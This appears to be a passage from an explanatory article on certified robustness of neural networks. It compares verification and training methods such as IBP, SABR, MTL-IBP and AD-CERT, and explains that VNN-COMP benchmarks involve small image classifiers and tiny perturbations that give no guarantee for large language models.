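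Certified accuracy on the 500-image sample may differ considerably from that on the full test set. In the same comparison on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, a CC-Dist network had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images, while the average for this method on the full test set was 14.12%. That difference is too large to be chance, so the first 500 images were probably not typical. For TinyImageNet, certified accuracy on the first 500 images was slightly higher than accuracy under attack on the full set, 32.6% against 32.30%. This can happen because certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are lower and upper bounds on the true robust accuracy only if they are measured on the same images.

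Pure IBP training reduces accuracy more. After a systematic search for good training settings, Kaulen and colleagues obtained 71.40% standard and 55.54% certified accuracy with IBP at 2/255. With SABR, which computes IBP bounds only over a small box around the attack point, they reached 81.96% and 64.11%. At 8/255, the choice of method mattered much less for certified accuracy, with IBP reaching 35.35% and MTL-IBP 35.27%. MTL-IBP still had higher standard accuracy, at 54.18% compared with 50.98% for IBP.

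*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) introduces a newer method, AD-CERT, and claims the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks in every setting tested. In a controlled comparison, AD-CERT had on average 3.52 points more certifiability than CC-Dist but 1.69 points less standard accuracy.

Many published figures for the share of images covered by proofs are probably too high as estimates for new images, although the individual proofs remain valid. Researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main experiments for comparability. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results at 2/255 were always worse.

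### How large are the networks that verifiers can handle?

Most of these networks are small by current standards. The October 2026 preprint *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* includes networks with 166,406, 416,506 and about 1.05 million parameters. De Palma and colleagues report that a seven-layer network used in earlier certified-training studies has 17.2 million.

VNN-COMP 2026 also included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its queries vary only one pixel, and others vary all 150,528 input values. The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of difficulty. If only one pixel changes slightly, most ReLUs may stay stable, so a large network can be easier to verify than a small one whose whole input varies.

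The perturbations are small too. On TinyImageNet and the reduced ImageNet, the usual tolerance is 1/255, a single step in each color value. In a benchmark on indoor robot cameras, Ladner and colleagues give the examples of a 0.01-millimeter camera movement and a 0.00025-degree rotation. A proof for such a region does not cover a larger movement, a change in lighting or an object in front of the camera.

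The competition includes transformers, the type of network behind large language models, but only small ones. The two vision transformers have two and three layers, with three attention heads each. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced the standard layer normalization with batch normalization. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a tolerance of 1/255, α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 queries undecided.

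The sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, comes closer to language models, but the network being verified is not one. Sentence-BERT, a language model, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verified network takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, with about 4,200 parameters in total. The input region is the smallest box containing the numbers for a set of reworded versions of a sentence.

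A proof therefore covers those rewordings and everything else in the box, but a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The small classifier fails at the 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in this benchmark, but finding out how many of them a user could trigger by typing would take further work.

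Research on verifying larger language models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite "ZonoGPT", a 2026 preprint by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, described in its subtitle as a step towards verifying large GPT models. But none of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe contains a text-generating model, and all the certified accuracies above come from image classifiers. Those accuracies provide no guarantee for a text-generating model with billions of parameters.
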